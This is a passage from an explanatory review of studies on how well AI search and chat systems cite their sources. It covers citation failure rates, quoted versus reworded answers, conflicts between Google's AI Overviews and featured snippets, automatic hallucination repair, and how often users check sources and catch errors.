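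The paper's summary also presents a share of responses as a share of users, stating that "up to 96% of users" encounter a misleading citation. The study had no users, and the figure is the share of responses from the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 Fast with at least one citation that failed any of three tests. The lowest share for any model was 71.3%. The tests were fidelity, suitability, and whether the page's purpose suited the question. An advertisement cited for a factual question would fail the third.

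Such high shares are easy to reach when responses have many citations. If each citation independently had a 20% chance of failing, 87% of responses with nine citations would contain at least one failure. A response counts as failing even if its only fault is an accurate citation to an unsuitable blog.

The 30.6% also excludes dead links. Between 2.1% and 15.5% of each model's citations led to pages that the researchers could never reach. GPT-5, for example, cited a US climate assessment at a government web address that had closed months earlier. Earlier tools had the same problem. In March 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and link. The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, often with invented or broken links.

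### Why 30.6% and 11.0% are different measures

The audit of AI Overviews by Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found that 11.0% of claims were unsupported. CiteTrace's figure is almost three times as high, but the two can't be used to compare the systems' reliability because the audit counted claims and CiteTrace counted citations.

Suppose an answer makes one claim and cites three pages for it, only one of which supports it. The audit would record an unsupported claim rate of 0%. CiteTrace would record two failures among three citations, a rate of 67%. The audit would also count support from a page cited elsewhere in the answer, while CiteTrace checks only the page attached to the claim.

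The audit is stricter in other cases. It includes claims without a citation, which CiteTrace cannot evaluate. It also counts a claim as unsupported if a cited page contradicts it, whereas CiteTrace leaves such claims out of the 30.6%.

The audit's figure therefore indicates how often an overview's claims have no support in any of its sources. CiteTrace's figure is closer to the chance that a reader who follows one link won't find the claim there. The two numbers could differ widely even for the same answers, and the studies also used different systems and different kinds of question.

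### Smaller citations and automatic checks

Two papers from autumn 2025 try to make citations easier to check. *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for citing parts of sentences. Its example is the question of when the Great Barrier Reef became a UNESCO site. The source passage has a sentence that begins "Designated a UNESCO World Heritage Site in 1981" and then lists threats to "the reef". Citing the whole sentence would include the irrelevant threats and still not name the reef. The sub-sentence citation highlights only the opening words and an earlier piece of text that names the Great Barrier Reef.

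By this standard, exactly one full sentence was the right unit for 15% of the 800 examples that the researchers annotated by hand. Another 35% needed only part of a sentence, and 50% needed several separate pieces. The researchers chose the examples to cover all three cases, so the proportions may differ for real questions.

They then trained small models on these examples and on machine-written ones that had passed a quality filter. The models learned to produce shorter, more readable citations. The researchers scored these citations by how closely their wording matched the hand-made ones and by GPT-4o's ratings. Those scores do not show whether people check answers faster or catch more errors. For the leaflet, a citation in this style would highlight "It is safe for pregnant women" and "Tamorel", to supply the missing name without adding words to the source.

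Qian and colleagues' VeriCite checks support automatically before the reader sees the answer. It uses an entailment model φ, which takes a passage p and a statement s:

φ(p, s) = true if p entails s, and false otherwise.

A language model first drafts an answer with citations. For each statement, the program joins the cited passages into one text, runs the check φ on the statement and that text, and deletes the statement if φ returns false. The language model then goes through the retrieved passages one at a time and writes a short answer from each one it judges useful. The program checks the statements in these answers too, and labels each one that passes with the passage it came from. The language model then combines the remaining statements and their citations into one answer.

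In the Pellorin example, the check should delete the advice about missed doses and the sentence with the invented reason about blood flow. It would also delete the correct warning about kidney disease in that second sentence, unless the language model had written the warning separately in its answer from page 1. Qian and colleagues report a significant improvement in citation quality on four sets of questions with five open models, with answers about as correct as those of competing methods. But the usual scores for citation quality also come from entailment models, so some of the gain may only reflect agreement between checkers.

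Entailment models do especially poorly on statements that need several sources. "The limit is six tablets a day, but most people over 75 should not take Pellorin" draws on both pages of the leaflet. Neither page entails the whole sentence, so a program that tests one page at a time will reject it. VeriCite joins the cited pages when it checks the draft, which helps if the draft cites both, but its passage-by-passage stage cannot produce such a statement.

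The checker can also reject supported statements, as HallOumi did with 16 of the 100 health statements that Agnoli and colleagues checked by hand. A system that deleted everything HallOumi rejected would remove much sound advice.

The entailment check misses other errors. VeriCite's last step rewrites the approved statements with an instruction to keep their meaning, but no entailment check follows, so if the rewrite drops a "not", the error stays in the answer. An entailment model can also accept the Pellorin dose without its daily limit, because the leaflet does state that dose.

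## Answering the same questions by quoting and by writing

Studies of copied and generated answers usually differ in their test questions and definitions of error, so their error rates are hard to compare. Worledge and colleagues gave the same 480 questions, of four kinds, to seven systems, ranging from one that only copied passages to one in which GPT-4 answered from memory. Thirty-one annotators rated the answers and checked the citations.

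### How the comparison worked

Some of the questions were real Google searches, and others were Google searches with "Explain to a third-grader:" in front. The rest were multi-step questions, which need facts from several passages, and health questions, for which the dataset supplied articles from the medical website WebMD.

Five of the systems each represented one degree of rewording, from extractive to abstractive, and all used the same source passages. The extractive system showed passages of about 1,000 characters each. For the quoted answers, GPT-4 read the passages and replied with word-for-word quotations joined by a few words of its own. It wrote ten versions of each answer, and the researchers kept the one with the fewest unquoted words. On average, 82% of the words in these answers were quoted. GPT-4 then rewrote each quoted answer into paraphrased, entailed and abstractive versions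 without seeing the passages again.

This design isolates the effect of paraphrasing. If a paraphrased answer takes longer to check than the quoted answer it came from, a difference in sources can't be the reason. The drawback is that the paraphrased answers could not use anything in the passages that the quoted answers had left out.

The remaining two systems attached at least some of their citations after writing. In one, GPT-4 answered from memory, and Google's Vertex software then looked for supporting sources. The other was Google's Gemini app in August and September 2024, with its "Double-check response" feature, which links sentences to web pages.

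Annotators rated each answer's fluency and usefulness from 1 to 3. They then took one sentence at a time, decided whether its cited sources supported everything in it, and marked which citations supported anything at all. A timer ran while they made the decision about full support. People read at different speeds, so the researchers divided each time by the same annotator's average for quoted sentences:

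relative checking time = seconds spent on the sentence ÷ that annotator's average seconds per quoted sentence

No annotator checked the citations for the same question in two versions, because familiarity with the sources would have made the later check faster.

### Usefulness against support

Annotators found the answers more fluent and useful the further the wording moved from the sources. Worledge and colleagues report that usefulness rose by over 200% from the copied passages to GPT-4's answers from memory. This can't be a rise in the average score, because the scale runs from 1 to 3 and the largest possible rise is 200%. The figure may refer to the share of answers with the top score. It is better evidence that usefulness rose than of how much it rose.

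About 74% of the sampled quoted answers got the top score for usefulness. The copied passages were at a disadvantage because they averaged 236 words, compared with 57 for the quoted answers, and the instructions reserved the lowest score for answers that missed the question or had too many irrelevant details. Shorter excerpts, like Google's featured snippets, would probably have scored better.

These ratings measure how useful an answer seemed to annotators, who did not have to know whether it was correct. When asked which of two films had the older director, Gemini chose the one whose director was born in 1956, even though it gave 1937 as the other director's year of birth. In a separate survey of 200 people, those who had used both search engines and chatbots preferred search engines for high-stakes questions, partly because they could see where the information came from.

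Support for the answers fell as their usefulness rose. GPT-4's answers from memory had less than half the citation coverage (the share of fully supported sentences) of the copied passages, which are their own sources. The table combines the sentences from all four kinds of question and separates two ways a sentence can lack full support.

| Type of answer | Average length in words | Sentences with full support | Sentences with no citation | Sentences with citations but not full support |
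|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted | 57 | 90.3% | 6.6% | 3.1% |
| Paraphrased | 60 | 88.7% | 3.3% | 8.0% |
| Entailed | 33 | 85.2% | 3.0% | 11.9% |
| Abstractive | 38 | 76.2% | 10.0% | 13.8% |
| GPT-4 from memory, with Vertex citations | 34 | 43.5% | 38.3% | 18.3% |
| Gemini | 48 | 16.8% | 69.7% | 13.5% |

The last column matters more to someone deciding what to trust, because partial support is harder to notice than a missing citation. Paraphrasing alone raised the share in that column from 3.1% to 8.0%, although GPT-4's instructions were only to reword the answer.

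The entailed answers did worse per answer as well as per sentence. The annotators judged the same number of answers at each degree of rewording, and they found about 92 sentences of this kind in the entailed answers and about 43 in the quoted ones. The comparison per answer matters because entailed answers put more information into fewer sentences, which could inflate their percentage.

Gemini's 16.8% (15.0% when Worledge and colleagues average across the four kinds of question) mainly reflects missing citations. The app never gave a sentence more than one link and gave most sentences none. That was a choice about how to display sources in 2024, so the figure is weak evidence of how closely Gemini's current models follow a source.

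### How long people took to check

Annotators took over 40% longer to check a paraphrased sentence than a quoted one, even though both were supposed to contain the same information. Checking GPT-4's answers from memory took up to three times as long.

Some of the extra time came from the number of citations. Quoted sentences that had any citations averaged 1.19, while sentences with Vertex citations averaged 3.14, and each citation could send the annotator to another passage. But Gemini's sentences had only one citation each and still took longer than any of the reworded answers based on the shared passages. Checking times also rose with the degree of rewording among fully supported sentences, so the extra time didn't come only from searching for support that wasn't there.

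Quotations were also easier to check because a program had already matched them word for word to the source. Annotators were told they could trust the wording, so they only had to judge whether the context changed the meaning. Other readers may not have such a check. Without it, they would have to compare the wording too, and quotation would save them less time.

Entailed answers were shorter than quoted ones, but in this study that did not make up for the slower checking. They averaged 33 words, compared with 57 for quoted answers, yet checking a whole one took about as long or longer. Paraphrased answers were especially slow to check because they were as long as the quoted ones and had no quotation marks to guide the reader. This comparison includes only answers with a citation in every sentence, which may have been the easiest to check.

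### What the quoted answers lacked

The researchers looked for faults in the quoted answers that scored below the top mark for usefulness. An answer could have more than one fault.

| Kind of question | Weak answers examined | Too long | Premises without the conclusion | Unsuitable style | Answer in the passages but not quoted | Answer missing from the passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google searches | 40 | 37.5% | 10% | 2.5% | 25% | 27.5% |
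| Explanations for a third-grader | 39 | 43.6% | 7.7% | 71.8% | 12.8% | 5.1% |
| Multi-step questions | 40 | 62.5% | 52.5% | 0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Health questions | 25 | 80% | 8% | 0% | 4% | 8% |

These samples are small (52.5% of the weak multi-step answers is just 21), but the pattern makes sense because a quoted answer can't shorten a sentence much, draw a conclusion that no source states, or replace a difficult word.

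One example is the earlier question of whether two films had directors from the same country. Its sources contain all the necessary facts.

| Version | How it deals with the question |
|---|---|
| Quoted | Four quotations name the directors and describe Enrique Dawi as "an Argentine film director" and Reg Traviss as "a British film director". The user has to compare them. |
| Paraphrased | Dawi receives credit for "his contributions to Argentine cinema" and Traviss for work in the British film industry. There is still no conclusion. |
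| Entailed | "No", followed by the two directors' nationalities. |

The paraphrase is worse than the quotation here because it omits the director's nationality, which the user needs. A director could contribute to Argentine cinema without being Argentine. On multi-step and health questions, paraphrased answers were no more useful than quoted ones, and usefulness rose only at the entailed degree.

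Drawing a conclusion also makes new mistakes possible. One entailed answer began, "Yes, Vavan and Kukuyevka are not located in the same country". The "Yes" is the wrong answer to the user's question, but the rest of the sentence is correct. A list of quotations might have been tedious, but it would have avoided this error.

For the third-grader, every step away from the source helped. The quoted answer to a question about the hierarchy of the Episcopal Church included the words "bicameral" and "synodical", while the entailed version compared the church to a big team. The entailed version also said that the members "work together to make sure everyone agrees", citing a sentence that mentions only an emphasis on shared authority. Worledge and colleagues rightly present this answer as an example of the value of rewording, but its claim about agreement goes beyond the source, because people can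 share authority without agreeing.

When a quoted answer fell short of the top score for usefulness, the paraphrased version reached it in 65.4% of cases and the entailed version in 89.6%. The true effect is probably somewhat smaller, because the researchers picked quoted answers that had scored badly, and some of those would have scored higher with a different annotator or on a different day.

Quotation also depends heavily on the search step. On a sample of 300 Google searches and third-grader questions, the systems that worked from retrieved passages gave no answer to 44, mostly because the search had failed, while Gemini declined 13. On 300 multi-step and health questions, where the datasets supplied the passages, the same systems always answered and Gemini declined 42.

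### How the citations failed

Worledge and colleagues reviewed citations that annotators had marked as supporting nothing in their sentence, and sorted the genuine errors into three groups.

| Type of answer | Wrong citations | Claim out of context | Source shares only keywords | Source less specific than the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted | 3 of 1,383 (0.2%) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Entailed | 23 of 998 (2.3%) | 1 | 8 | 14 |
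| GPT-4 from memory, with Vertex citations | 34 of 193 (17.6%) | 5 | 23 | 6 |
| Gemini | 28 of 244 (11.5%) | 1 | 21 | 6 |

All three errors in quoted answers involved context. In one, the user asked about the right to property under India's constitution, and the system quoted a statement that it is a "legal right but not a Fundamental Right". The quote came from a multiple-choice exam question that asked students which of several statements were correct. The statement is true, but the quoted part of the page did not present it as fact.

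Most errors in the entailed answers came from added detail. When citations from Vertex and Gemini failed, it was mostly because the source shared vocabulary with the sentence but did not support it, which is how post-hoc citation tends to fail. For a sentence about why people use plain English, Vertex cited a style guide meant to make the International Organization for Standardization's own documents "easily understandable". The purpose is similar, but the guide is not about plain English.

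All seven systems date from 2024, and current models would probably make fewer of these citation errors. The extra time needed to check reworded text is less likely to have changed, because a reader still has to compare the answer's wording with the source's.

### Why one study found 0.2% and another 30.3%

Three wrong citations in 1,383 is a rate of about 0.2%. Zhang, Wan and Bansal found problems in 30.3% of extractive summaries, a rate about 140 times as high. Both studies looked at accurately copied text, but they counted different things, which explains most of the gap.

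Worledge and colleagues counted citations, while Zhang, Wan and Bansal counted whole summaries, each of which had several chances to go wrong. An average quoted answer had 57 words, 82% of them in quotations that averaged 14.5 words, or about 3.2 quotations per answer. If errors were independent, the share of answers with at least one would be

1 − (1 − 3/1,383)^3.2 ≈ 0.7%.

The definitions also differ. The 30.3% includes summaries that were merely unclear, such as those that began with "But" or contained a "she" with no name before it. Worledge and colleagues treated such faults as a matter of usefulness. When a user asked who plays Jack's mother in the television series *30 Rock*, the quoted answer began, "From 2007 to 2012, she had a recurring role", and never named the actress, Elaine Stritch. Zhang, Wan and Bansal would call this an incomplete coreference, but Worledge and colleagues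 recorded it as a failure to find the answer in the passages. At most about 5% of the summaries had an error that gave them a meaning the article did not support. Comparing that figure with the 0.7% is fairer and reduces the difference to a factor of about seven.

Different checking methods could explain some of the remaining difference. Annotators searched every summary for specific problems. In the study of quoted answers, a single citation only had to support one claim in its sentence, and the researchers reviewed only the citations that annotators had rejected, so the count omits any misleading quotation that an annotator accepted. Annotators rejected 16 quoted citations, and the researchers overruled 13 of those decisions. If all 16 had been real errors, the rate per answer would be about 3.5%, not far from 5%.

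The quoted answers were probably also better because GPT-4 chose its quotations to answer a particular question and could add a few words to connect them or supply a name. The 16 summarising systems were older, had no question to guide them and could add nothing. The lower rate is probably the better guide for a capable model that quotes full statements and introduces them, while the higher rate is more relevant to software that only strings copied sentences together.

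### Google's two kinds of answer on the same page

Google sometimes displays an extractive answer and a generative one for the same search. For *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025), Hu, Baumann and colleagues collected results for 1,508 questions about pregnancy and baby care on 8 and 9 April 2025. People had typed most of these questions into Bing, and the rest were positive, negative and neutral versions of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a food is "safe" or "unsafe". The researchers judged the answers by hand.

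| Measure | AI Overviews | Featured snippets |
|---|---|---|
| Appeared for | 84% of questions | 32.5% of questions |
| Highly relevant to the question | 96.6% | 88.7% |
| Most relevant part highlighted, where anything was | 95.5% | 89.5% |
| Advised consulting a medical professional | 11% | 7% |

The difference in relevance is consistent with the results from Worledge and colleagues, since a system that writes its answers can tailor them to the question. The comparison is loose, because the rates cover all the overviews and all the snippets, which often answered different questions. The low rates of medical cautions are also hard to interpret, because nobody has established which of these questions need a caution. A question about how long baby acne lasts, for example, may not need one.

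Some of the highlighting left out words essential to the meaning, an error also found in copied text. When the question was whether brie is unsafe in pregnancy, the page warned that pregnant women "should avoid" soft cheeses with a white coating. Google highlighted the description of the cheeses but not the words "should avoid".

An overview and a snippet appeared together on 322 result pages and were inconsistent on 32.3% of them. Their numbers conflicted on 18.7% of the pages. On another 11.8%, they differed in other ways, such as the conditions they attached or how serious they made a risk sound. They directly contradicted each other on only 1.8%, about six pages. Someone who reads only the highlighted words would see inconsistent answers on 40.7% of the pages. Answers to questions that begin with "when" were inconsistent most often, with conflicting numbers on 57.4% of pages.

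Some of the inconsistencies are mild. One overview gave "a few weeks or months" for baby acne to clear, while the snippet gave a few days to a couple of weeks. Another overview recommended starting cereal at around six months, while the snippet included cereal among the foods a child can eat by seven or eight months; both can be true. The three people who judged consistency agreed reasonably well in a test on 100 examples, but they used a loose definition. The figure of a third is therefore better read as the share of pages that could confuse a parent than as the share with an error.

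Hu and colleagues did not check which answers were correct, and a disagreement alone doesn't show which one is wrong. One overview warned that feta can be unsafe in pregnancy, while the snippet beside it listed feta among the safe dairy foods. The danger comes mainly from unpasteurised milk, which can carry *Listeria*, so the overview could be right about unpasteurised feta and the snippet about pasteurised feta. The audit also can't show whether writing answers instead of quoting them caused the disagreements. A snippet comes from a single page and an overview usually from several, so the two could conflict even if both matched their sources. In a wider range of searches a year later, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found that the cited pages supported 89.0% of the claims in overviews, which suggests that differences between sources explain a good part of the conflict.

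Google may already be filtering out some of the worst overviews. The researchers found 157 overviews that were in the code of result pages but hidden from users. Of these, 16% had low relevance, compared with about 1% of the visible ones. Among the hidden overviews that shared a page with a snippet, only 31% were consistent with it.

The paper also warns that snippets rely more on commercial websites than ordinary results do. Sites in the categories "Business" and "Shopping" supplied 12.0% of snippets and 7.9% of ordinary results. However, the classification service the researchers used had put NHS Inform, Scotland's public health information service, under "Business", and that site supplied about 15 of the 47 snippets in that category. Without NHS Inform, the shares would be about 9.0% and 7.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

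### Deleting, replacing or rewriting a bad claim

A system can also combine the two approaches by generating an answer and then repairing it with copied text. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, published in August 2026, compares this with deleting or rewriting the unsupported claims. The researchers started with RAGTruth, a collection of generated texts in which people have marked whatever the source does not support. A detector selected 916 texts that seemed to contain such errors. Only 134 of them were answers to questions, and the rest were summaries and descriptions written from structured data.

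A program split the texts into 7,926 claims. A language model, Qwen2.5-32B, then read each claim with its source and judged whether the source supported it. The researchers turned the model's probabilities for the words "Yes" and "No" into a score:

P(support) = P("Yes") ÷ (P("Yes") + P("No")).

The program sent the 3,014 claims that scored below 0.5 to a repair step. One version deleted them all. Another tried to replace each claim with the most similar piece of source text, and deleted the claim if the replacement failed a check. The last version used a smaller model to rewrite each claim, tried a replacement if the rewrite failed, and deleted the claim if the replacement failed too.

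For example, one source reported that a woman could receive a 15-year prison term, and the generated text added that she "was arrested on March 26". Deletion removed the whole claim, including the prison term. The other two versions kept the prison term and dropped the date.

Three language models then judged whether each repaired text still contained anything unsupported.

| Measure | No repair | Deletion | Replacement | Rewriting |
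|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text kept | 100% | 64.3% | 74.8% | 80.1% |
| Texts with unsupported content, according to Qwen2.5-32B | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| According to Llama 3.1 70B | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| According to Gemma 2 27B | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |

All three judges ranked the methods in the same order, with deletion leaving the fewest problems and rewriting the most. For Llama, the small difference between replacement and rewriting could be due to chance. The methods also overlap, since the rewriting version deleted 1,642 of the 3,014 claims when its rewrites and replacements failed the check.

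The judges disagreed widely about the size of the improvement. Deletion reduced the share of faulty texts by 39.2 percentage points according to Qwen and by 4.3 according to Gemma. Qwen had also selected the claims to repair, so its result partly measures whether deletion removed the problems it had flagged. Before any repair, Gemma accepted only 2.3% of the 176 texts in which people had marked no errors, while Qwen accepted 25.6% and Llama 21.6%. Agreement between pairs of judges was low, with Cohen's kappa between 0.07 and 0.48.

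Deleting claims at random would also have reduced the share of faulty texts, because a shorter text has fewer claims that could be wrong. If Qwen were equally likely to flag each claim, independently of the others, deleting 38% of them at random would have lowered that share from 93.6% to about 82%. The actual figure was 54.4%, so the program removed claims that Qwen would flag much more often than random deletion would have.

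The program also removed many claims that were good by human standards. The researchers could match 2,584 of the rejected claims to the human markings, and people had found nothing wrong with 1,549 of them. The program edited 83.5% of the texts in which people had marked no errors, and deletion shortened those texts by about a quarter on average.

Nobody rated whether the repaired texts were still useful. One answer, a set of computer instructions, told the user to find the "Default browser" section, where the source had "Web browser". Rewriting corrected the name. Replacement inserted the source's sentence along with its label, "Step 4". Deletion left the user without that step, and a judge that checks only for unsupported text would count this as an improvement.

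## Whether showing sources helps people catch errors

Automatic checks miss some errors and delete some sound claims, so most assistants leave the final check to the user and display sources for that purpose. For a source to correct a mistake, four things have to happen:

1. The user opens the source.
2. The user finds the passage that matters.
3. The user can tell whether the passage supports the answer or only resembles it.
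4. The user changes their answer.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) makes a similar division in its review of research on AI advice, separating doubting an answer from checking it, and trying to check it from succeeding. Nearly all of the 18 studies it lists measured whether people relied on the AI, but only six looked at whether people checked its answers. The evidence for the four steps must therefore come from several experiments, none of which measures all four separately.

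### How many errors remain

A simple formula shows how the steps combine:

remaining error = e × (1 − c × d)

Here e is the share of answers that are wrong, c is the chance that the user checks a wrong answer, and d is the chance that a check exposes the error. The first step determines c, and the second and third determine d. The formula assumes that everyone who sees an error drops the answer. If only a fraction r of them do, d becomes d × r.

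Suppose that 10 of every 100 answers are wrong.

| Chance of checking (c) | Chance that a check exposes the error (d) | Wrong answers left per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 9.9 |
| 10% | 80% | 9.2 |
| 10% | 100% | 9.0 |
| 50% | 80% | 6.0 |
| 100% | 80% | 2.0 |

When people check one answer in ten, even a perfect source helps them catch only one error in ten. If they catch 80% of the errors they check (d), they would have to check 62.5% of the wrong answers to halve the errors. A developer who halved the error rate (e) would get the same result without any work from the user.

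The formula leaves out the harm done when people check a correct answer and reject it, as they sometimes do. It also leaves out the possibility that sources make an answer look more reliable to people who never open them.

### How often people open sources

The best evidence on everyday searching is Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, which used the browsing records of 900 American adults for March 2025. People clicked a link inside an AI summary on 1% of their visits to pages with a summary. Pew probably missed some clicks, because it tracked only the first three links in each summary and reran the searches in April to find out what the summaries contained. But even if the true rate were 5%, and people caught 80% of errors when they clicked, 9.6 of every 10 errors would still go uncaught.

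People also clicked ordinary search results less often when a summary appeared (8% of visits, compared with 15%). The summaries may not have caused all the difference, because Google shows them mostly for questions and long searches, where people may behave differently anyway.

Experiments have found higher rates of source checking. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, recorded whether people moved the mouse over a citation. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran an online experiment and also watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) compared several chatbots and found that ChatGPT's users checked sources the most.

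| Study | What counted as a check | How often it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Clicking a link in Google's AI summary | 1% of visits |
| Ding and colleagues | Moving the mouse over a citation, which displayed the web address | 9.8% of answers with citations |
| *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* | Clicking a reference in ChatGPT | About 12% (about 22% for moving the mouse over one) |
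| Kim and colleagues, experiment | Clicking at least one of three links | 25.8% of answers with links |
| Kim and colleagues, think-aloud study | Checking sources that ChatGPT had supplied | 30 of 47 cases |

People seem to check more often when the setting is more like a test. In the think-aloud study, participants worked on a video call with a researcher, who had suggested they could ask for sources. The lower rates are probably closer to ordinary use, though many ordinary searches are too trivial to need a check. The studies don't show how often people would check an answer about a medicine they were about to take. Ding and colleagues, whose participants asked their own questions, found no significant difference in checking between political, factual and complex questions.

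In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people were no more likely to check wrong answers than correct ones, which makes a low overall rate of checking matter more. When an answer came with links and no explanation, they clicked a link for 28.2% of the correct answers and 27.9% of the wrong ones. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link and 45 clicked at every opportunity. Cases with a click took 2.11 minutes on average, compared with 1.08 for the others, which may be why so many people didn't click.

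### Trust without checking

Ding and colleagues tested whether citations affect trust even when they are irrelevant. They asked 303 people to put ten questions of their own to a chatbot, which answered with up to three sentences from GPT-4. Participants were randomly assigned to see zero, one or five citations. For some of those who saw citations, these were the top Google results for the answer's text, a form of post-hoc citation. For the others, they were links picked at random from those found for other people's questions.

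On a scale from 1 to 10, average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be chance. According to the paper's summary, trust rose even when the citations were random, but its regression results support this only weakly. Relevant citations raised trust by an estimated 0.39 points. The estimate for random citations was 0.27 points lower, an increase of about 0.13. An increase that small could also be chance, since the random group had roughly 870 answers and ratings typically varied by more than two points.

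People who checked a citation trusted the answer less, but they chose what to check and may have picked answers they already doubted, so this doesn't show that checking lowered their trust. When people checked random citations, their average trust was 7.55, no higher than for answers without citations. The web address alone probably revealed that the source was about something else. Most bad citations in real assistants point to sources on the right subject, so their addresses would reveal less.

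A much larger experiment gives firmer evidence that links raise trust. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 Americans Google's AI-generated answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. Reference links raised people's trust in the answer and their willingness to share it. The increase was greater among people without a college degree. When the questions were analyzed separately, the increase was significant for only three of the nine.

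Li and Aral also report that invalid references raised trust as much as valid ones. But for the invalid version, they replaced only one reference with a broken, irrelevant or invented one in seven of the nine tasks. In the other two, Google's own references already included invented ones, so both versions contained them. The experiment therefore shows only that people either don't notice one bad reference in a set or don't mind it, a weaker finding than the paper's summary implies.

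Another group read the same text formatted as a featured snippet and trusted it more than people who saw it as an AI answer without references, although a second statistical test supported this difference less strongly than the others. Apparently, people can find model-written text somewhat more credible when it looks like an extract.

In this experiment, people with more trust clicked more and spent less time on the results, but Ding and colleagues found that people who checked had less trust. The two studies recorded different actions, and neither randomly assigned people to check or not. People may open a source because they doubt the answer, or because they already believe it and are interested in it.

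### Articles, passages and explanations compared

The most direct evidence on the second and third steps comes from Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. They gave 162 people tables of information that an AI had supposedly extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. Each article had five answers to check, such as the location of the study and its main finding. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong.

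The researchers made the wrong answers by asking a language model for plausible errors. One article described an attempt in Scotland to protect the capercaillie, a large grouse, by feeding its predators. The correct answer for the main finding was that nest raids fell from 53% to 22% and the number of chicks per hen rose by 130%. The wrong answer was that breeding success rose by 35% and predator sightings fell by 70%.

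Participants marked each answer as correct or incorrect with one of three aids, 54 people to each:

- the full article as a searchable PDF
- three paragraphs from the article, which a BM25 search had selected for their similarity to the answer
- an explanation that a language model had generated

The paper gives the first three rows of the table below. The last two are derived from them.

| Measure | Full article | Three passages | Generated explanation |
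|---|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Judgements that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Average seconds per right judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Wrong answers accepted (derived) | about 26% | about 19% | about 60% |
| Correct answers rejected (derived) | about 9% | about 16% | about 2% |

For the derivation, let p be the share of correct answers that people accepted and m the share of wrong answers that they accepted. Then

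acceptance = 0.7p + 0.3m

accuracy = 0.7p + 0.3(1 − m).

Subtracting the second line from the first and rearranging gives

m = (acceptance − accuracy + 0.3) ÷ 0.6.

For the full article, this is (0.715 − 0.857 + 0.3) ÷ 0.6, or 26.3%. The calculation assumes that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong in every group, which may be slightly off because the researchers excluded some responses. In their own comparison of accuracy on wrong answers, the explanation group did worst, scoring 1.18 standard deviations below the article group and 1.78 below the passage group. This fits the derived figures, which put it 33 percentage points below the article group and 40 below the passage group.

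The differences in overall accuracy were small enough to be due to chance, but they obscure most of the differences in how the groups judged the answers. People with explanations accepted nearly everything, which was the right decision for 70% of the answers. They were as confident in their judgements as the other groups, and they trusted the AI that produced the answers more (5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 and 4.3).

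Explanations in general may be less harmful than these, because the experiment used a one-sided kind. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and "explain why it thinks the answer is correct or not", but they instructed the model to "justify why this answer is appropriate". The model still explained why some wrong answers were wrong, and the researchers kept those explanations. The model was also small (GPT-OSS 20B) and ran on a low reasoning setting. A stronger model with neutral instructions would probably have exposed more errors. But the result is still relevant to ordinary chatbots, because a chatbot that explains its own answer is also arguing for a conclusion it has already given.

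People given the passages took less time than people given the full article, and they accepted no more wrong answers. The 7-point difference in the passages' favour could be chance. But the passages also led people to reject more correct answers. Out of 100 answers, the passage group would accept about 6 wrong ones and reject 11 correct ones, while the article group would accept about 8 wrong ones and reject 6 correct ones. Irons and colleagues speculate that people preferred to reject an answer when the passages were too short to confirm it. The passage group couldn't open the full article to check.

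The effect of the aid also depended on the kind of answer. For short facts, such as the location, accuracy was about the same with all three aids. For lists and summaries, people with the full article did significantly better than those with explanations and somewhat better than those with passages, though the second difference was not significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. This may be because the evidence for a list can be spread over more than three paragraphs.

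The best aid also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose only 5 answers in 100 were wrong and people behaved as they did in the experiment.

| Aid | Wrong answers accepted per 100 | Correct answers rejected per 100 | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 1.3 | 8.7 | 10.0 |
| Three passages | 1.0 | 15.1 | 16.0 |
| Generated explanation | 3.0 | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| None, accepting everything | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 |

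People shown the explanation now make the fewest mistakes, but only because they accept almost every answer. The total counts both kinds of mistake equally, though they are rarely equally bad. Someone who rejects a correct dose may lose a few minutes looking it up, while someone who accepts a wrong one may take too much. People would probably also become less careful if errors were rare.

We can learn almost nothing from these results about c, the share of answers people check, because Irons and colleagues excluded responses from people who had not opened the supporting material and replaced participants who had skipped it repeatedly. The experiment instead gives estimates of d, the share of errors people catch when they do check, of about 74% for the full article, 81% for passages and 40% for explanations. If people checked only a tenth of the answers, 10 errors in 100 answers would fall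 to 9.3 with the full article, 9.2 with passages and 9.6 with explanations.

Those values of d may be higher than they would be in ordinary use. Participants knew their job was to find errors, and many wrong answers conflicted with the article in every detail. One put the Scottish study in Alberta, Canada. A generated answer that changes a single number in an otherwise accurate sentence would be harder to catch. But the participants were members of the public, and professionals who know the subject might do better.

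### After people open a source

In June 2024, 16 people in the think-aloud study by Kim and colleagues each used ChatGPT to answer three questions. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of the 48 tasks, and in nine of those the participant submitted the same wrong answer. Researchers use the term "overreliance" for accepting an AI system's wrong answer.

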